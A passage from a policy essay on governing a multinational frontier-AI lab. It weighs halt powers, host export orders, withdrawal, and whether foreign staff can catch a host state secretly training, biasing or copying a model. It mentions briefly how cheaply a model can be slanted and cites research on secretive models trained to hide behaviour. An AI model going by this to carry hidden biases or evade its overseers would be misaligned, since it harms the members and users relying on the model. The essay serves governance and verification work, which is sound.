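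Members could abuse the power to call a halt, for instance to hold back a model that competes with their own companies. A time limit reduces the damage, but four members could renew a halt indefinitely. The treaty might require them to publish their reasons after the second extension, or let an independent panel end a halt that the evidence does not support. A long dispute would do the most harm in an emergency, when the members needed the model to find and repair software flaws before an attacker exploited them.

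#### The host's export orders

> Before the first training run, the host changes its law so that the lab's staff and inspectors and the members' governments need no export licence to enter the site or use the model. If the host blocks them anyway, the service moves to the second site and the host loses its votes until it lets them back in.

None of the three regimes provides such an exemption. IAEA inspectors have legal immunities, but these protect people and documents, and an export order could still cut off the service. The Huawei centre in Oxfordshire is the best evidence that the clause is necessary, because American trade restrictions disrupted an inspection programme that Britain had agreed with the Chinese company. Eurodif shows that a claim on a product can be worthless while the plant's owner refuses to deliver.

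Writing the exemption into the host's law in advance makes it harder for a minister to stop the service by letter, because the host's courts could enforce it, though its parliament could still repeal it. Losing its votes would barely deter a host that had seized the only copy, so the clause that removes them would have force mainly if there were a second site in a country that would not side with the host. The treaty should also bind members that supply chips and software, because they could otherwise cripple the second site from abroad.

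#### Withdrawal

A member may leave after giving twelve months' notice. During the notice period it keeps the service but loses access to new models and training records. The lab repays the member's share of unspent funds by a formula in the treaty. If the host gives notice, inspections continue until its last day, and the lab moves its weights, records and staff to another member before the host leaves.

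The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and declared its withdrawal complete a few weeks later, so the notice period gave other states little time to respond. A year's notice would give the members of a joint lab longer to issue new key shares and arrange a new site, but only if the host honoured it. The financial formula is a response to Eurodif's failure. The French and Iranian governments argued about a loan for more than a decade after that relationship ended.

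The lab can enforce these terms against an ordinary member by closing its account and cancelling its inspectors' passes. They are harder to enforce against the host, because nobody can verify that it has deleted its copy, and moving a frontier lab's chips abroad could take longer than a year. The other members could make leaving expensive for the host by holding back part of its investment until the move was complete, but they would need to have put that money somewhere the host could not reach.

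## Whether staff from rival states can police one another

A joint inspectorate would visit the lab for a few days at a time, while the lab's own staff are there every day. Several proposals therefore rely on the staff to detect violations. If a joint lab hired engineers, guards and testers from several member states, somebody from another country would be nearby when the host started an undeclared training run, slanted a model or copied the weights onto a disk. Unlike inspectors, they would not need to request entry. But an engineer who can spot a secret training run also learns how the lab trains its models, and may report both to their home government.

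### Overseers who also do the work

In early 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

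The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could stop countries from making bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to show that somebody was using a lawful plant for an unlawful purpose, which is much harder than finding a plant that should not exist. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants with its own staff. Anybody else who opened a mine or built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

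The Authority's staff would also do research, even on atomic explosives, so they would be the first to learn of new dangers. Governments could run small research reactors and power plants under licence, and the Authority would send scientists to the research sites as both researchers and inspectors. Engineers who gave a power plant technical advice would learn how the operators ran it. The consultants expected this to be "far more effective than any direct attempt to inspect". They also thought interesting work would attract better people than policing alone.

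Nobody ever tried the plan. The United States presented a version of it at the United Nations later in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One thing that alarmed Moscow was the prospect of foreign inspectors and factory managers on Soviet territory.

A joint lab would have only part of the Authority's advantage. A treaty could ban competing labs, so any undeclared lab would itself be a violation. But the host would be most likely to cheat inside the lawful lab, using the same chips and desks as the legitimate work. To deal with that kind of cheating, the consultants proposed that international staff run the dangerous plants themselves.

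Belfield similarly argues that his allied partnership would find it harder than a single government to hide the start of a large training run, because a joint project has to tell its partners when the run will start, how long it will last, how much computing it needs and which data it uses. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid a fund from even the vice-president and Congress. He also thinks a leader would struggle to secretly persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack.

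Belfield is writing about allies, however, and calls a joint American and Chinese lab neither feasible nor desirable. CERN and the International Space Station do include rivals, but their work has few military uses. The partners in his proposal would also know about a training run because the project had told them, which doesn't show that their employees would notice a run the host had decided to hide.

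Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements treat staff as witnesses. Scher and Thiergart say whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. States could use these soon because they require little new technology. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices cheating would require and how loyal they would be.

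Baker and colleagues counted the people developers credited with their models. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, Meta 222 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 712 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many others, such as data centre maintenance staff. If each of 85 people had, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of disclosing a violation, the chance that at least one would disclose it would be 57 per cent. If the host used only ten carefully vetted people, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent.

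Such small teams could become normal as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The host could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another possible witness.

### What an engineer, a security officer and an evaluator could notice

Different jobs expose different offences.

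| | Secret training run | Biased model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who assigns work to the chips | Thousands of chips busy with a job that nobody can explain | Little, since a short extra training job looks like many others | A job that reads the whole file for no clear reason |
| Security officer | Rooms that the usual staff can no longer enter | Nothing | A large outgoing transfer, or a disk in a bag |
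| Evaluator | A model whose abilities no declared run can explain | Answers that change with the user's country | Nothing |

An ordinary employee is much more likely to notice a big, slow offence than a small, quick one. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and the host secretly uses 20,000 of them for two months. Everybody else's work would slow down, and the engineer who assigns the chips would want to know why. Copying the weights takes minutes, and planting a bias takes far less computing than the host used in this example. The secretive models in *AuditBench* that learned from example conversations needed only 6,000 conversations, and a few chips could probably finish that training in hours.

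A secret project also needs people, and colleagues notice when somebody is missing. *Article IX* of a draft treaty to restrict AI research provides for interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics, and for monitoring where they live and work. A note to the treaty text cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If a dozen of those people stopped coming to meetings for two months, their colleagues would ask where they were. A joint lab could learn of such absences from its own staff, without tracking anyone's movements outside work.

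#### How they could report home

An employee who notices something suspicious can help only if they can report it. At sites with the strictest security, staff may have to leave their phones at the door, and the host's security officers would watch the outgoing connections, so an engineer who saw a suspicious job could not send a message home from their desk. They could talk to a diplomat in the evening, but the host might treat that as espionage.

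Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers meet employees regularly and in person, show them in confidence some of what their employer has declared, and ask narrow questions that both sides have agreed on. In a joint lab, the inspectorate could see every employee for twenty minutes a month, including the host's own nationals. It could show each employee the list of declared training runs and ask whether they knew of any large job missing from it. If everyone attends, the host cannot tell from the meeting schedule who complained. Employees who lie for the host would also have to keep their stories consistent from month to month.

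The founding treaty should list what employees may tell the inspectorate and their own governments. Dates, chip counts and model names would be enough to expose a secret training run, and they would reveal little about how to train a model. Without such a list, any conversation could lead to a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals.

### Two signatures from two countries

Crews who handle nuclear weapons work under a two-person rule, so that nobody can tamper with a weapon alone. A joint lab could apply the rule to copying the weights, starting a large training run or changing the hidden instructions the model receives in every conversation. The software would carry out these actions only after two authorised employees from different member states approved them. Belfield describes a stricter form, in which the chips themselves start a training run only when all parties have given cryptographic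 approval.

Suppose twenty people may approve requests, ten of them from the host state. They can form 190 pairs, and in 45 of these both people come from the host. Requiring each pair to include two nationalities rules out those 45, so the host has to persuade at least one foreigner to approve a request.

The rule fails when two people collude, and how easily that happens depends on who chooses the second person. If each of the ten foreign approvers had, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of giving in to a bribe, a threat or a friend's request, a host that could ask them one after another would have a 40 per cent chance of finding one who gave in. If a computer picked the approver at random, the host's chance would be 5 per cent on any single request. The host could keep submitting the request until a willing approver came up, so the software would also have to send every refusal to the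 other members.

An approver can also help with misuse unintentionally. Someone who approves fifty requests a day will stop reading them, and someone who doesn't understand a training job can't tell whether it does what the requester claims. Approvers therefore have to know the work well enough to do it themselves, which means they could also take that knowledge home to their own state.

Approvers from different countries aren't necessarily independent of one another either. Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan already share secret intelligence. A British approver might hesitate to refuse an American colleague, particularly if the British government had asked them not to make trouble. The lab could sort its members into groups of close allies and require approvals from two different groups. But when inspection teams in Korea in the 1950s drew their members from two opposing groups,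 half of the inspectors turned out to be taking orders from one of the armies they were inspecting.

### The neutral inspectors in Korea

The Korean truce of July 1953 forbade both sides to reinforce their armies. They could replace a worn-out aircraft only with another of the same type. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which had to check this. A country counted as neutral as long as its troops had not fought in the war. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

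The Commission had twenty inspection teams of four officers, two from each pair of countries. Ten teams watched the ports of entry, five in the north and five in the south, and the other ten were to investigate suspected violations elsewhere.

In the north, the teams had to give two hours' notice of an inspection and could not see original documents. At the railway station in Manpo they checked about four trains a week, all of which the North Koreans had announced, and the loads always matched the declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, toured the stations at Sinuiju in November 1953 and found boxes of apples and some scrap metal. He thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides.

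In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a visit to the airfield at Uiju because it believed North Korea had secretly brought in fighter aircraft in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that no visit was necessary. Tomáš Smetánka explains why in the conference volume *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, using records he found in the Czech foreign ministry's archives. At a secret meeting, a Chinese officer had told the two delegations to stall while his side prepared the site.

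The team arrived two days after the request and found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's logbook to find out whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the truce, but the base commander refused. The four countries could not agree on a report. A few days later the Czechoslovak delegate complained to the Chinese that more than 46 hours should have been enough to empty the airfield.

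Smetánka counts about a hundred such meetings in the Commission's first year. Chinese officers used them to tell the Polish and Czechoslovak members what line to take at the next session. The two delegations even had to accept or decline social invitations together. One Czechoslovak officer who knew about the meetings attempted suicide and was treated at an American medical facility. The Chinese recommended moving him even if he did not survive, or finding another way to stop him from talking.

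The inspectors also faced accusations of spying. Time's *The Mess in Korea* reported American concern that the Poles and Czechoslovaks were collecting useful information in the south through "legal, above-board snooping" around docks and airfields, where the truce gave them a right to be. Later records support the suspicion. Prokop Tomek, another contributor to the conference volume, cites a 1974 directive under which the Czechoslovak delegation also gathered intelligence.

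The UN Command did not keep to the rules either. Grafström found it careless with its reports on combat equipment, and from April 1954 the teams in the south faced restrictions much like those in the north. The Polish delegate had already told his Chinese partners that the teams in the south had been too eager, because the UN side could now demand equally thorough inspections in the north.

These teams visited the ports but did no work there, so they saw little that their hosts did not want them to see. An engineer in a joint lab would see the chips every day, so Korea is weak evidence on whether working staff notice cheating. It is better evidence on what happens after somebody does. The Swiss officer at Uiju asked the right question but could not pursue it, because the base commander could refuse him and two of the four members could block a report. A joint lab could let any single employee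 report to all members without a vote, and let the others attach their objections. The host should never choose the foreigners who watch it.

### What insiders have taken

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together. Like the members of a joint lab, they shared secrets, in this case centrifuge designs, so each depended on the others' security. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he helped translate German documents on the newest machines. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

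Frits Veerman, a technician who shared an office with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported them to his superiors. By his account they told him to keep quiet, and he later lost his job. The Dutch authorities moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975 but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said decades later that the CIA had wanted to let Khan carry on so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

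In this case, working side by side led to fairly early detection. The warning failed because Veerman could give it only to his employer, which had reason to avoid a scandal. Britain and West Germany had as much to lose as the Dutch, and a direct channel to them might have served him better. That supports having staff report to every member state at once.

Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows how the same thing can happen at an AI company. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding, a software engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them for training. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was setting up an AI company in China. A colleague once scanned his badge at the door of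 a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding needed no approval to read those files because reading them was part of his job, and his colleague seems to have thought of the badge as a favour. Both men took knowledge, and a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed them down. Neither case shows how often such thefts happen, since companies and courts learn only of thieves who are caught, and many thousands of Google engineers have stolen nothing.

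### Weighing detection against leaks

The numbers below are invented to make the two effects easier to compare. Suppose each foreign employee has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation by the host and a 3 per cent chance each year of leaking important secrets. If employees act independently, the chance that at least one of n employees detects the violation is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

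| Foreign staff | Somebody detects a violation | Somebody leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 46% |

The first five people raise the chance of catching the host by 67 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 14. The next five raise them by 22 and 12 points. From the eleventh person on, each addition raises the chance of a leak by more than the chance of catching the host, because somebody will probably have done so already, while each newcomer is nearly as likely as the first to be the only one who leaks.

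A leak and an undetected violation are not equally bad, so the eleventh person is not a natural limit. The right number of foreign employees depends on how much the host has to gain from a violation. In the invented example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a 31 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter the inspected state when the gain was modest, and two foreign employees would provide it. When the gain was twice as large, the required chance of detection rose to 93 per cent. Reaching it would take about twelve employees, and the yearly chance of a leak would then be 31 per cent.

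The lab risks a leak every year, but it benefits from detection only if the host cheats or would have cheated without the foreigners there. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 53 per cent with five foreign staff and 78 per cent with ten. Members who think their host would probably behave anyway are accepting a large risk for little expected benefit. Those who think the foreigners keep the host honest will find the risk easier to accept, but they cannot observe the violations that the foreigners' presence prevents.

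#### Where the assumptions fail

The most doubtful assumption is that each staff member detects violations independently. Five foreigners in one office see much the same things, so together they may be little more likely to notice a violation than one person would be. The host can also hide a project from all of them at once. If it did so in half of all cases, five foreign staff would detect 34 per cent of violations instead of 67, ten would detect 45 per cent, and no number could detect more than 50 per cent.

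The 20 per cent also has to cover noticing a violation and reporting it. If people who notice something speak up only half the time, each person's chance of catching a violation falls to 10 per cent. Five foreign staff would then catch 41 per cent of violations and ten would catch 65 per cent. Protecting people who report therefore improves detection about as much as doubling the number of foreign staff, and it doesn't increase the risk of leaks.

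A government that orders one of its citizens to copy the training records will probably ask its other citizens on the staff too, so five employees from one country may carry hardly more risk than one. With five employees from five countries, more governments could order a leak, but the employees are also less likely to agree to overlook misconduct.

False reports would waste the lab's time and damage trust. If each of five foreign staff had a 4 per cent chance a year of making one, either by mistaking an innocent job for a violation or by accusing the host to please their own government, the members would face at least one false alarm in about 18 per cent of years. The fingerprints and logs that the lab sends to all members would help to settle these quickly.

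#### A few good positions

The observers' positions matter more than their number. Two observers who each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together detect it 75 per cent of the time, more often than five with a 20 per cent chance each. Even if their positions gave the two more to steal and raised each one's chance of leaking to 5 per cent a year, the yearly chance that at least one leaked would be about 10 per cent, lower than for the five.

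Whoever assigns work to the chips sees every large training run, and whoever controls the outgoing connection sees every large transfer. The members could give these two jobs from the table to foreigners and rotate the people who hold them, so that the host has little time to befriend or frighten any one person. A third foreigner, among the evaluators, could look for bias.

### Compartments blind the observers

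The usual defence against spies is to divide a secret project into compartments, so that each employee knows only what their own work requires. RAND found that knowledge about training can leak in a single conversation, and compartments limit how much one person can reveal. In a lab with five compartments, someone who leaked everything they knew would give away only about a fifth of the secrets.

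Compartments reduce detection too. Suppose the lab spreads ten foreign employees evenly over the five compartments. A violation inside one compartment then has two foreign witnesses instead of ten, and the chance of detection falls from 89 to 36 per cent. Restoring it to 89 per cent would take ten foreign employees in each compartment, or fifty altogether, and the chance that at least one of them leaked in a year would be 78 per cent. The host could also carry out the violation in a compartment with no foreign employees, where the chance of detection is zero.

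Strict security would reduce the number of witnesses in other ways. Belfield notes that many government sites admit only citizens, or even only people born in the country, and exclude anyone with close friends or relatives in an adversary state. A lab with those rules could not employ staff from a rival state. He also expects such security to slow research and make people harder to recruit.

Secrecy can also damage judgement. Belfield calls it a main contributor to the American panics about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Cold War, when too few people could check the claims. In a joint lab, host nationals working in their own compartment might convince themselves that a partner was stealing the model, with nobody present to object. Belfield recommends a habit of internal debate, strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by legislators and courts.

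The lab can reduce the conflict by putting foreign staff in compartments where they would see cheating without learning much about training. The employee who assigns the chips needs to know how many chips each job uses and for how long, but not which data mixture it uses. The officer at the outgoing connection counts bytes, and an evaluator needs the model's answers. These positions still reveal some information that would interest a competitor, such as the size and length of a training run, but far less than a job on the training team would.

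This arrangement leaves a gap in the oversight of small training jobs. A host that slants a model with a few thousand examples would do it inside the training team, which has no foreign staff. The members could put one foreigner on that team and accept the risk, or rely on the evaluators and the inspectorate's searches of the training records.

### When the host sends the foreigners home

Foreign staff can watch the host state only while it lets them in. The American order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign employees on the day it arrived.

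Korea is an older example. In late 1954 a South Korean official warned the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors to leave within a week, according to a speaker in a United Nations committee debate. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the Commission's inspections in the south, blaming violations by the north and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. Jonsson reports that the Commission's secretariat was left with four hours to act before the suspension took effect on 9 June. The Commission then withdrew its teams from the north as well. A year later, soon after the United States announced that it would bring atomic warheads to South Korea, the UN Command declared that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons.

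*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) conceded that the proposed international Authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. The report relied instead on warning time, since a seizure would be an unmistakable danger signal and the country would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war. Similar plants in other countries would keep the seizing country from gaining an advantage.

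A host that shut foreign staff out of a joint lab would send just as clear a signal, but the other members would have almost no time to respond, since the host could use a finished model the same day. Members could gain a little time by tying the machines' operation to their staff's presence. If new training runs and copies of the weights required approval from two countries, the host could not authorize them alone. If members also had to renew the decryption key every week, they could refuse to do so as soon as their people lost access. A host willing to open the machines could get around both measures.

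A careful host that wanted to remove foreign staff would do it gradually. It could delay visas, fail to replace people who leave, or move foreigners to dull work one at a time, citing a security concern each time. The treaty should therefore set a minimum number of foreign staff for the most important positions and treat any shortfall as a violation, whatever the explanation.

### Spying for a partner and spying for an outsider

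The 3 per cent chance of a leak combines two kinds of loss. An employee might pass secrets to their own government, which helped to pay for the lab, or to a state outside the project. If the yearly chances per employee are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, then with ten foreign employees there is an 18 per cent chance of a leak to some member in a year and a 10 per cent chance of a leak to an outsider.

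Both foreigners and Americans spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, worked at Los Alamos with the British team and passed bomb designs to the Soviets. Belfield says that his case influences American worries about letting allies in, but adds that several of the other Soviet spies were Americans. A rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs but not the American spies.

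After the war the United States denied Britain access to the bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952, helped by what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos. They had learned it, without stealing anything, while doing the work they were sent to do.

A joint lab could tolerate some leaks to its members. They paid for the research, and the treaty could promise them the training methods after a few years, which would leave them less reason to spy. The other members could also deter spying by threatening to suspend a member's votes or access. None of this works on an outsider. Khan's employers could do nothing to Pakistan, and the designs went on to three more countries.

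A leak to a member can turn into a leak to outsiders. The member will keep the stolen methods in a national lab that is probably less secure than the joint one, and foreign intelligence services can steal them from there. The member can also use the methods to prepare its own model and then leave, and the others would lose a partner and its funding.

The way the lab hires foreign staff affects whether it is more at risk of leaked secrets or of unreported suspicions. Staff on loan from a government will report home about the host, because that is partly why they came, and will also report the training methods if asked. Staff the lab recruits directly, as the 1946 consultants wanted for the Authority, owe less to any government, so they are less likely to pass on secrets but also less likely to take their suspicions to a minister who could act on them. The lab could put staff on loan in jobs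 where they see chips and outgoing data, and recruit directly for the training team.
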